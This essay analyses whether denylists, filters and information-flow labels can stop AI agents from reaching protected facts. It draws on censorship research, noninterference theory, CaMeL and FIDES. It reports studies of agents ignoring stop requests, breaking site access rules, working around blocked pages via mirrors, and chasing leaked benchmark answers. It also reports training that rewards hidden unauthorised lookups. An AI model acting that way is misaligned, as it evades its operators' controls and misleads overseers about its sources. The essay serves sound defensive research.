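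The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why so few people try to get around blocks in *Censored* (2018), which compares censorship to a tax on information. Friction here means the time, money, effort or risk that a restriction adds without making access impossible, although Roberts uses the word mainly for inconvenience and treats fear of punishment separately. Most people's demand for any one piece of information is elastic, meaning that it drops sharply when friction increases. If a foreign news site takes ten minutes to reach and a domestic one opens at once, most people read the domestic one.

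Roberts analysed a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. About 60% had ever used the internet, and of those, 52% knew that the national filter, the Great Firewall, existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of all respondents had ever bypassed it. The others mostly said they didn't know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear.

Even people who know how to get around a block may not bother. In 2017 Ukraine made internet providers block VKontakte, a Russian social network, but people could still use it legally through a VPN. Just north of Crimea, at least 90% of users were still logging in a month later, but they posted far less. The drop was as large among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones.

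In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what people would do if getting past China's firewall were free and took little effort. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already had a tool for this and offered one to a random two-thirds of the rest, free for 18 months. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

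Of the students who received only this offer, 55% activated the tool, while 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs within a week. Regular users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news. Fear is unlikely to explain this, since most people who used the tool also visited pornographic sites with it, although the researchers had told them that it logged their browsing.

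If the Varnholt agent behaved like these students, the examiners could leave the answer sheet unblocked and it would rarely look.

### What makes people look harder

Chen and Yang gave another group the same tool and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they sent the students newsletters about blocked news sites, but these made little difference to what the students read. They then gave the students four short quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find each answer within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition, which the firewall blocked.

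During the quizzes, students who had activated the tool read that site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, up from almost nothing. They kept reading it after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the encouraged group paid to keep the tool when the experiment ended.

An agent taking an exam is more like the students during the quizzes. It has a question to answer, it does better if it answers correctly, and the answer is on a page the filter blocks. Chinese censorship is effective because demand for blocked information is low, but the agent has a reason to look for it from the start.

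A block can also give people a motive to get around it. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts told Henry Farrell that a study of this block with Will Hobbs found that many people then got past the firewall for the first time. In a sample of location-tagged posts from mainland China, the number of daily Instagram users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who stayed needed a VPN. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in the iPhone download rankings overnight.

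Those VPNs also gave access to everything else the firewall blocked. New Twitter accounts in the sample rose more than 600% on the day of the block, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within days they were also discussing the Hong Kong protests. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia rose by about 160,000. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. The block reduced Instagram use, but it weakened other blocks that had worked for years.

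They expected the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and punishment is unlikely. A crisis can have a similar effect. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that the pandemic had such an effect in its early stages.

People don't need a special tool to get around a block when a replacement is easy to find. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, YouTube banned Russian state media channels worldwide. *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and Raaschou-Pedersen, 2025) analysed over 12 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. Activity on the banned channels disappeared, but users looked for similar content elsewhere, and engagement rose on less visible pro-Kremlin channels.

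Something similar could happen on the Varnholt exam. Suppose the examiners block a web archive because it holds the answer sheet, but the agent needs old yearbooks from it. The agent will look for another archive, which may hold both the yearbooks and the answer sheet. Overblocking can give even an honest agent a reason to search places where the protected fact is available.

### How agents respond to blocked pages

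*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested what 13 models do when they can't open the page a user has asked for. The obstacles included deleted pages, logins, paywalls and rules against bots, and trying again didn't remove any of them. The study used an artificial web to set each of 225 requests under three conditions. In the first, the page was open. In the second, it was blocked, but a legitimate copy or another version of the same work was available elsewhere. In the third, the agent could find nothing useful, or only misleading look-alikes. Another 180 tasks replayed obstacles recorded on real websites.

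Blocking the page cut the agents' average success rate in the artificial web from 89.4% to 43.7%. So friction affects agents as well as people, which fits the drop in scores when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face. But the 43.7% includes cases in which the agent succeeded by admitting that it couldn't get the page. An examiner would care more about how often it got the information anyway. Where a legitimate copy or version existed, agents got the information from one 35.2% of the time in the artificial web and 70.1% on the real websites.

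| Model, on the real websites | Got the information from a legitimate copy or version, where one existed | Broke a site's access rules, in all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.5% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next | 77.3% | 6.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 71.6% | 10.6% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 71.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.7% | 11.7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 70.1% | 17.7% |

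Liu and colleagues built the test to find agents that are good at working around broken links, so they count finding a copy at another address as a success. Somebody maintaining a denylist would count it as a failure. But the figures don't directly predict how a denylist would perform, because the agents could use a web archive, which an examiner might block. The user had also asked for the information, and nobody had told the agents to stay away from it.

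The study does show how the effort of another attempt differs between people and agents. A person has to spend time and attention getting around a block. The agents averaged 3 to 5 steps when the page was open and 7 to 26, depending on the model, when they had to find its content elsewhere. A step is a single action, such as a search or a page request, and usually takes seconds. Operators can cap the number of steps, as Liu and colleagues did at 60, but a tight cap also limits legitimate research.

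Agents vary in persistence as much as people do. Most models took more steps when no legitimate source existed than when one did, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37. Claude-Haiku-5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol gave up in fewer than 10. A model that gives up early can still perform well, since GPT-6.1-Sol also had the best record on the real websites. A cap on steps would probably stop persistent agents before well-informed ones.

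An agent is more likely than a person to know other ways to reach blocked information. Nearly half of the Chinese internet users in Roberts's survey didn't know about the firewall and the ways around it, whereas a language model has usually read about archives and preprint servers in training. Newer and larger models also use that knowledge better. In the artificial web, Qwen3-8B found a legitimate source 11.1% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the later Qwen3.8-27B. But the later model also broke access rules more often, in 13.6% of tasks compared with 7.3%.

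An agent that starts each task with an empty memory has to find its way around a block every time, whereas people who installed a VPN for Instagram still had it the next day. This helps the operator, but the advantage is lost if the agent keeps notes or shares them. Blocked news spreads slowly among people. When one of Chen and Yang's students had read about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If agents share a notes file, one agent's discovery is available to all of them.

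### Telling an agent not to look

An operator can also tell an agent what is off limits. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check how much disk space was free on a server. The agents had valid credentials, but when they connected, the server displayed a notice prohibiting automated access, with a request to disconnect, and did nothing to enforce it.

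Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time they received the notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o withdrew in 55% to 75% of trials, and an open model, Llama 3.3, mostly didn't engage with the notice. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its instructions said the server's owner had authorised the check. That may have been the right decision, but it means an agent can treat its task instructions as permission to ignore a site's notice.

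Asking an agent to stop partway through a task worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 trials. They never mentioned the request when it appeared at the end of a command's output, and when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials. A separate program that ended the run whenever the stop notice appeared worked in all 120 of its trials, across six models.

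These models are old, the samples are small, and the agents had little to gain from checking a disk. Liu and colleagues tried instructions on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in the artificial web. They expanded the prompt to include the access rules and a checklist for reporting its answer. The share of tasks in which the model broke a rule fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. It also found more legitimate sources, up from 52.0% to 62.7%.

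The second change should worry the examiners because the rules prohibited certain ways of getting information, but not the information itself. The agent could therefore follow the rules more closely and still learn more. An instruction not to visit exam-answers.example would have the same gap. The examiners would do better to tell the agent not to use posted answers to this exam, wherever it finds them. A language model can understand that rule, although a denylist can't express it.

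Whoever blocks an agent should probably also be open about it. Censors have reasons to hide their blocks. In one of Roberts's experiments, people who ran into a page announcing a block were more likely to keep reading about the topic, and Zittrain and Edelman found that blocked sites in China were hard to tell apart from network faults. But an agent that receives a fake network error has good reason to look for a copy, as a good assistant would with any broken link. An open refusal at least gives a compliant agent a reason to stop. Neither Munirathinam nor Liu and colleagues compared open refusals with disguised ones, and Sonthalia and colleagues found that one agent turned to a mirror even after an open refusal.

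### Finding an answer by accident or on purpose

Instructions affect only what an agent chooses to do, and some leaks don't involve a choice. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, told agents not to use answer keys or solutions from exam-preparation schools. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, audited all 35,752 attempts. In the cases the paper describes, the answer had appeared in a search snippet and the agent's final answer matched it, but none of the agent's queries had targeted an answer key. The benchmark scored those attempts zero, though it found no evidence that the agents had sought the answers deliberately.

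These agents seem to have followed their instructions and received the answers anyway. A filter on the search results could have prevented that without covering every copy on the web, because the agents weren't looking for another one. Against accidental retrieval, a denylist has much the same advantage as censorship has when people aren't interested in the blocked material.

An agent can come across a hint about a benchmark answer by accident and then pursue it deliberately. Pang and colleagues describe an agent whose search results for a BrowseComp question included a discussion with a title suggesting that one of the benchmark's answers might be wrong. The agent reasoned that the title could refer to its own question, opened the page and read the corrected spelling of a name. The grader still marked its answer wrong, for reasons that aren't in the record. Blocking the page in the fetch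 tool would have stopped the agent from opening it, but the agent had already seen the title and had a reason to look for the correction elsewhere.

Training can strengthen that reason. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) includes a research task in which the agent can search the web or use a lookup tool that returns the correct answer. The tool's documentation restricts its use to analysts and internal reviewers. If training rewards accurate answers regardless of how the agent got them, it can reward unauthorised lookups. It can also reward hiding those lookups, because the agent has to name its sources.

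Choosing the best of several runs can have a similar effect without any training. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined 312 runs in which coding agents built prediction models under rules about which data they could use. Ten runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Without those ten, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770. The rules covered data files rather than web pages, and none of the agents read the hidden test, but the same thing could happen on the Varnholt exam. If each run has a 3.2% chance of breaking a rule, as in this study, an examiner who runs an agent 20 times has about a 48% chance of getting at least one run that breaks a rule, and may well select such a run by choosing the highest score.

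A low average rate of rule-breaking is less reassuring when someone is looking for the best result. Examiners can reduce the incentive to break the rules by cancelling any score that depended on a leak, as *JFinBench* did, but they have to detect the leak first.

### Logs without fear

Saudi experts had to worry about who might read the logs. An agent can't go to prison, and a cancelled score affects its later behaviour only if somebody uses that score to train it or to choose between models. Losing the threat of punishment matters less to the operator than it seems. According to Roberts, ordinary people in China run little risk of punishment for reading blocked material, and the government saves intimidation mostly for journalists, activists and other prominent people. Inconvenience and lack of interest are the main reasons most people there don't read it.

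Punishing agents could also backfire. An operator could end a run after one blocked request, much as some Chinese filters temporarily cut off a user's access after a forbidden request, but an agent can request a blocked page by mistake. Penalizing a model in training for every leak that gets noticed might teach it to leave its source out of the final answer.

Logs are much more complete for agents than for people. Chen and Yang recorded about 1.5 billion clicks but couldn't tell what students read on Facebook or searched for on Google, because those sites encrypted their traffic. An operator who runs an agent's tools can record every query, every URL and all the text that came back, then check whether the sources the agent cites are the ones it used.

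Someone still has to read the whole log. To keep the audit manageable, *JFinBench* gave its reviewing model only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each tool output, so the model could have missed an answer in the middle of a long page. Reviewers who discover a problem late can still correct an exam score, but they can't take back weapon instructions that the agent has already given to a user.

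## Can a rule about addresses guarantee that an agent does not learn a fact?

Reviewing an agent's logs can reveal a leak only after it has happened, so an operator who wants to withhold instructions for a weapon would rather have a guarantee before the agent starts. A working denylist guarantees that no request goes to a listed address. A guarantee that the agent does not learn a fact is a different claim, which computer scientists have been able to state precisely since 1982.

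### Two guarantees

Two versions of the web could differ only in the year the Varnholt observatory recorded its first comet and in the pages that depend on that year. In the first version, the year is 1887. In the second, it is 1890, so the answer sheet lists 1890 and a biography puts the comet thirteen years after the observatory opened instead of ten. If the agent gets identical replies from both versions, whatever it requests, it can't tell which version it is in. If the replies are also identical for every other possible year, the agent can't learn the year from the web.

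This property is a form of noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined for computers with several users. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees.

Let *w* be a sequence of commands, with a record of who gave each one. Let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence after deleting every command from group *G*, and let see(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after *w*. Then *G* doesn't interfere with *u* if see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, *p*(*w*)) for every *w*. Suppose *G* can create, edit and delete a file that didn't exist at the start. If *G* doesn't interfere with *u*, then *u* will be told that the file doesn't exist, whatever *G* has done.

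On the web, *G* could be everyone who posts the Varnholt answer sheet. Suppose a student uploads it to a site that isn't on the denylist, and the agent downloads it and reads 1887. If we delete the upload from the history, the same request returns an error. The upload therefore interfered with what the agent saw even though the agent never contacted a listed address, so obeying the address rule doesn't ensure noninterference.

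Noninterference does not ensure that the agent obeys the address rule either. If exam-answers.example has a page of parking directions, an agent that got past the filter and read that page would break the rule without learning anything about comets.

| | Address rule | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | No request goes to a listed destination | Changing the protected information changes nothing the agent receives |
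| What a checker has to compare | Each request with the list | The replies in different possible runs |
| The agent reads an unlisted copy of the answer sheet | Holds | Fails |
| The agent reads parking directions on the blocked site | Fails | Holds |

Operators may need different versions of noninterference. The Varnholt examiners want the agent to give the same replies it would give if no copy of the answer sheet existed. The agent may still find the year in the observatory's yearbook, because the exam tests research. An operator withholding weapon instructions needs a stricter version, in which the replies don't depend on the protected fact at all, because it makes no difference to that operator whether the agent copies the instructions or works them out.

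### What a filter can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a running program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They include firewalls, and a filter that enforces a denylist works the same way. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps of the current run, not on what the program would have done in other circumstances.

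Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and cannot be undone later. Access control is a safety property because a forbidden request breaks the rule as soon as the program attempts it.

A monitor that sees only what an agent reads can't enforce a ban on information flow. Suppose the agent must not learn that the observatory's first comet came in 1887. A permitted page lists three events at the observatory in order, without dates: a fire, the first comet and a new telescope. The telescope arrived in 1888. If the comet had come in 1890, it would be last on the list, so the order reveals something about the comet's year. The monitor can't tell from the list alone whether the order would have been different. The number 1887, on the other hand, may reveal nothing about the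 comet. A seed catalogue printed in 1887 would be the same whichever year the comet came.

Adding more monitors of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Schneider points out that monitors working together enforce all their rules at once. If the examiners put one filter on search and another on fetch, they block more requests, but the combined rule still applies to one run at a time.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of rules that compare runs. It defines an ordinary property, such as access control, as a set of permitted runs. A hyperproperty, such as noninterference, is a set of permitted systems, with each system represented by all the runs it could produce.

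For some forms of noninterference, two runs are enough to expose any violation. A tester can run two copies of a system, give them different secrets and look for a difference in what the restricted user sees. The examiners could do this with a small stored collection of pages, giving the comet's year as 1887 in one copy and 1890 in the other. Any difference in the replies would reveal a leak. Matching replies would rule out a leak only for the requests they had tried, so a guarantee would also need a proof covering all other requests. They can't run this test on the live web because nobody has a second copy of it with the year changed to 1890.

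Search engines also vary their results for reasons unrelated to any secret. Clarkson and Schneider examined a family of definitions that allow for unpredictable variation by considering only which outputs are possible. No finite number of observed runs can prove that a system violates these definitions, because unobserved runs could produce the missing outputs.

Restricting a system can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, but removing the two fixed options makes the system always output the secret. Suppose a search tool returns one of three forum posts at random. One lists the comet's year as odd and another as even, whatever the true year, and the third repeats the answer sheet. If the examiners block the first two posts as unreliable,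 the tool will always return the correct answer.

The tool was also unsafe before the block. If it chose each post equally often, it gave the right answer two-thirds of the time, and an agent could find that answer by repeating the search. A definition of safety based only on which outputs are possible doesn't cover this kind of leak.

A monitor can still prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter rule that also rules it out. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. The monitor can enforce this ban within one run, but the ban blocks harmless messages as well as those that would reveal the file's contents.

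A denylist would guarantee that an agent didn't learn a protected fact from the web if it blocked every source that depends on the fact and its refusals revealed nothing about it. The filter can enforce such a list but can't check that it is complete. To complete it, somebody has to know which pages would be different if the fact were different. Cutting off all network access removes the need for that knowledge, but it also blocks every useful page.

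### Three harmless-looking pages

The examiners could overlook some of these sources because the pages don't mention the comet. Suppose the agent can open three permitted pages:

- A biography reports that the observatory recorded its first comet in the year after the great fire.
- A town history reports that the great fire happened in the year the railway reached Varnholt.
- A railway society's page gives 1886 as the year the line to Varnholt opened.

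| Pages the agent has read | What it can work out |
|---|---|
| Biography and town history | The comet came the year after the railway, but the date is unknown |
| Biography and railway page | The railway opened in 1886, but its connection with the comet is unknown |
| Town history and railway page | The fire was in 1886, but its connection with the comet is unknown |
| All three | The comet came in 1887 |

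If the comet had come in 1890, at least one of these pages would have to be different, but it could be any of them. The fire or the railway might have been later, or the comet might have come four years after the fire, so no one page is the obvious one to block.

Database researchers call this the inference problem. Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, give the example of a department with one female professor. If the department publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men, anyone can find the woman's salary by subtraction. One of their tables has a column of four counts that add up to 38. Even if the database withholds one, a reader who knows the total and the other three counts (7, 27 and 3) can work out that it is 1.

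So the database's operator has to withhold some harmless statistics as well as the sensitive ones. Choosing them is difficult because proving that nobody can work out a sensitive number exactly is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the database grows. Denning and Schlorer considered such proofs impractical for most applications. Unlike the operator, who knows everything in the database, the Varnholt examiners don't know everything on the web.

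Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach didn't cover unauthorised information that people infer from authorised information. If the examiners permit all three pages, the agent can get everything it needs to infer the fact without breaking a policy about who may send what to it.

An agent can also collect the pages in separate runs. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a secret split into *k* shares, with a rule that the system must never output all *k* shares across all its runs. If there are three shares, three runs could break the rule together by each outputting a different one, even though no single run would break it. An agent could do this with the Varnholt pages if it kept notes between runs. Clarkson and Schneider also show that if *k* has no upper limit, no fixed number of runs is enough to expose every violation. The examiners face a similar problem because they don't know how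 many pages somebody would have to combine.

In the exam, combining the pages is good research, and the examiners should allow it. Someone withholding a hazardous procedure would have to worry about such combining, because each step could be on a page that has an ordinary scientific use.

Prior knowledge makes inference easier. Denning and Schlorer note that a database may need to withhold a total for two people, because someone who knows one person's figure can subtract it to get the other's. An agent has similar knowledge from training. If it learned there when the railway reached Varnholt, it needs only the biography and the town history to infer the fact, so blocking the railway page does not prevent the inference.

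### What the model already knows

A network filter controls only what the agent receives while it is running. The model may already have the protected fact in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. If the examiners tested the same model on two stored collections, one with 1887 and one with 1890, the replies might match because neither collection revealed the year. The model could still answer 1887 both times from memory, so the test would show only that the agent hadn't learned the year from the collection.

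Developers can try to keep a fact out of a model's weights by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

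The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. On questions about the removed material, they scored no better than chance when the test scored each possible answer separately instead of showing the options together. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after the main training.

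O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with another model's help. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, but also saw the abstract, which contained the answer, in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book test. They could use knowledge they lacked once someone supplied it, and a search tool could do the same.

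A method called Circuit Breaking partly closed this gap. It trains a model further so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing, and models trained this way resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

These models were small, and the questions covered harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find hazardous text, a person could use it without the model, so the model may add little danger. This argument is less reassuring when the operator wants to keep the agent itself from learning something.

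Later work has made the knowledge harder to restore through training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless test case and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only about one 30th. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered data while also training it to predict medical text badly. At 1 billion parameters, that model needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

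Like denylists, data filters require somebody to identify everything that should be removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at scale as a critical challenge. Even small amounts of missed text can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

Even a perfect filter on training data would control only what the model learns in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, warns that a model trained without a capability may still acquire it through online retrieval. An operator who needs the agent not to know something therefore has to control both training and retrieval. The two controls can support each other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could remove sensitive knowledge from its model and put it in a database that the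 model can consult only for trusted users. Restricting access to the database would have little effect if the model already knew its contents.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows what can happen when only retrieval is blocked. The researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed document collection described earlier, in which annotators had marked the documents that supported each answer. They removed all the marked documents from the search index, so the agents could still search but would find only irrelevant or misleading material. The removal worked like a denylist that covered every known source.

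| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

A low score after sources are blocked doesn't show that an agent lacks the fact. When the models searched with the documents removed, they answered 6.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 26.1% from memory with no sources at all. A model got credit for a question if any of its four attempts was correct. Every model did worse with search than from memory, apparently because the remaining documents led it away from answers it already had.

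Agents seem to use what they remember to write search queries. In more than half of the logged queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. This fits the warning from Pang and colleagues that a strong model may guess answers and use search only to check them.

Models know much less about recent events. The same researchers wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which also builds questions from fresh facts, reports scores below 11% without tools and below 50% with them. For recent facts like these, an agent depends almost entirely on what it can retrieve, so a network restriction can matter far more than it could for a well-known event from 1887.

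### Reducing risk without a guarantee

Denylists can still be useful because they can reduce the risk of a leak. A guarantee has to cover every possible run, so one counterexample disproves it, but risk depends on how often leaks happen. Suppose an agent finds the Varnholt answer sheet in 200 of 1,000 runs without a denylist and in 20 of 1,000 with one. The denylist has prevented 90% of the leaks, although the examiners still can't guarantee that the agent won't find the answer sheet in the next run.

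Database researchers came to accept this kind of trade-off. According to Denning and Schlorer, most studies up to the late 1970s were discouraging because every control seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or impractical. Researchers then found controls that kept both the risk and the loss of useful information acceptably low. One control releases a table only if its cells contain enough records on average. In data from 27 databases, about 1% of cells described a single person when the average was 17 records per cell. The control doesn't guarantee anyone's privacy, and Denning and Schlorer say that setting it strictly enough for high security can withhold too many tables. They often prefer a looser setting combined with random noise in the published figures.

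A measured leak rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. If friction stops today's agent from looking for a mirror, a more persistent agent may find that mirror in most of its runs, even with the same denylist. A proof of noninterference would still hold for the new agent, because it covers every sequence of requests any agent could make.

The examiners may not need that proof, because 20 leaks in 1,000 runs can raise the average score on the comet question by at most 2 percentage points. But if an operator were trying to withhold weapon instructions, the same leak rate would mean the agent obtained them 20 times.

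## What can information-flow control do that a denylist cannot?

A denylist stops protecting a text once the text moves to an unlisted address. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead. Each piece of data carries a label, anything computed from it inherits the label, and the system uses the labels to determine where the data may go. If a program renames the Varnholt answer sheet, summarises it or passes it to another agent, the restriction still applies. But this only works for data that already has a label, and public web pages don't have any.

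### How a label follows a sentence

Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. Every file, variable or other container of data has a security class, which researchers who work on agents usually call a label. A flow relation specifies which labels may flow into which. With two labels, public and secret, public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one.

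When a program combines data with different labels, the result gets their join, the least restrictive label that still respects the limits on both. Denning's example is a system holding medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records gets the label {medical, financial} and may go only to places cleared for both. Under mild assumptions, the labels form a lattice, a partial ordering in which every pair has a least upper bound (the join) and a greatest lower bound. If every step obeys the flow relation, any sequence of steps does too, so the system can check one step at a time.

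Suppose the examiners label the answer sheet "exam" and everything else "public". They allow only public data into the agent's context, which is the text its model reads before choosing the next step. The sheet contains the sentence "The observatory recorded its first comet in 1887."

| What happens | Where the text is now | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A program downloads the answer sheet | sheet.html | exam |
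| Another program copies the sentence into a notes file | notes.txt | exam |
| A summarising model combines the notes with a public tourist guide and writes that the comet came ten years after the opening | summary.txt | exam, the join of exam and public |
| A script posts the summary on an internal site | wiki.example/varnholt | exam |
| The agent requests that page | Nowhere new, because the system refuses to put exam data in the context | exam |

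A denylist containing exam-answers.example would allow the last request, since wiki.example isn't on it. A filter that searched for "1887" would allow it too, because the summary doesn't contain the number. Information-flow control blocks the request because every program that handled the information passed the label on. A student who reposts the sheet on GitHub uses none of those programs, so that copy arrives without a label.

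Data can also influence a result without anyone copying it. Denning calls this an implicit flow and gives the example of a program that sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* started at some other value, anyone who checks it afterwards can tell whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. Similarly, a script that reads the Varnholt exam might write "early" to a public file if the year on the sheet is before 1888 and otherwise do nothing. To be safe, the system has to give that file the exam label whether or not the script writes to it.

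Changing a label can also leak information. If a file vanishes from a user's view when its label becomes more restrictive, the disappearance can carry a message. Denning's model leaves out covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is.

### When access depends on what the agent has read

Two labels aren't enough to protect the comet's date, which an agent can work out by combining the biography, the town history and the railway page. Each page is labelled public, and the join of three public labels is public, so the date is treated as public too. Denning notes that a database could control names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately, but somebody has to realise that the combination needs its own label.

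*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes an access rule that depends on what a person has already read. It comes from finance, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. The system groups competing companies together and records which files each analyst has opened. A new analyst may open anything, but opening one oil company's files rules out opening a competing oil company's. The analyst can still open a bank's files.

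The examiners could put the three Varnholt pages in one such group. The original rule would let the agent read only one of them, but since any two are harmless together, the examiners could relax the rule to allow two. An ordinary denylist can't do this because it permits or refuses each page regardless of what the agent has already read. Sandhu points out in the lecture slides *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that the policy needs labels that change over time.

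Brewer and Nash's model also restricts writing. Suppose one analyst can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies notes on Oil Company A into Bank A's files, the second can read about both oil companies. The model therefore forbids analysts from writing to one company's files if they can read another company's unsanitised information. A similar rule would stop an agent that had read the biography and town history from writing to a notes file used by another agent that had read the railway page.

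However, the system records only what a user has opened on it, so it can't distinguish an agent that learned the railway date in training from one that has read nothing. The examiners also can't group the three pages until they realise that the pages belong together.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Recent work on agents has revived labels, mainly to prevent data theft and prompt injection (instructions hidden in what an agent reads). In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other, called the quarantined model, reads that text but has no tools.

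Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants.

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of its tools. It writes a short Python program that looks up the applicants, summarises the result and sends the summary to Julie.
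2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the database's reply in a variable. The planning model never sees the reply.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and the policy uses that record to allow or deny the call.

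An instruction hidden in the database could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks with planted instructions, while keeping task performance comparable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in performance, with systems of this kind completing up to 30% fewer tasks.

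The Varnholt examiners would probably lose more than that, because CaMeL's planner has to foresee every branch before it has any results, while a researcher often learns where to look next from the page just read. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and which similarly need to react to what they see. The planner had to write a complete branching plan before seeing the screen, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

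Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. Each piece of data has a label showing whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then

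- pass the variable to another tool without reading it,
- have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or
- open it, after which the context takes on the variable's label and FIDES may refuse some later actions.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. The policy can require that no untrusted text has influenced an important action, or that every recipient of a message is allowed to read its contents.

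Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
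|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

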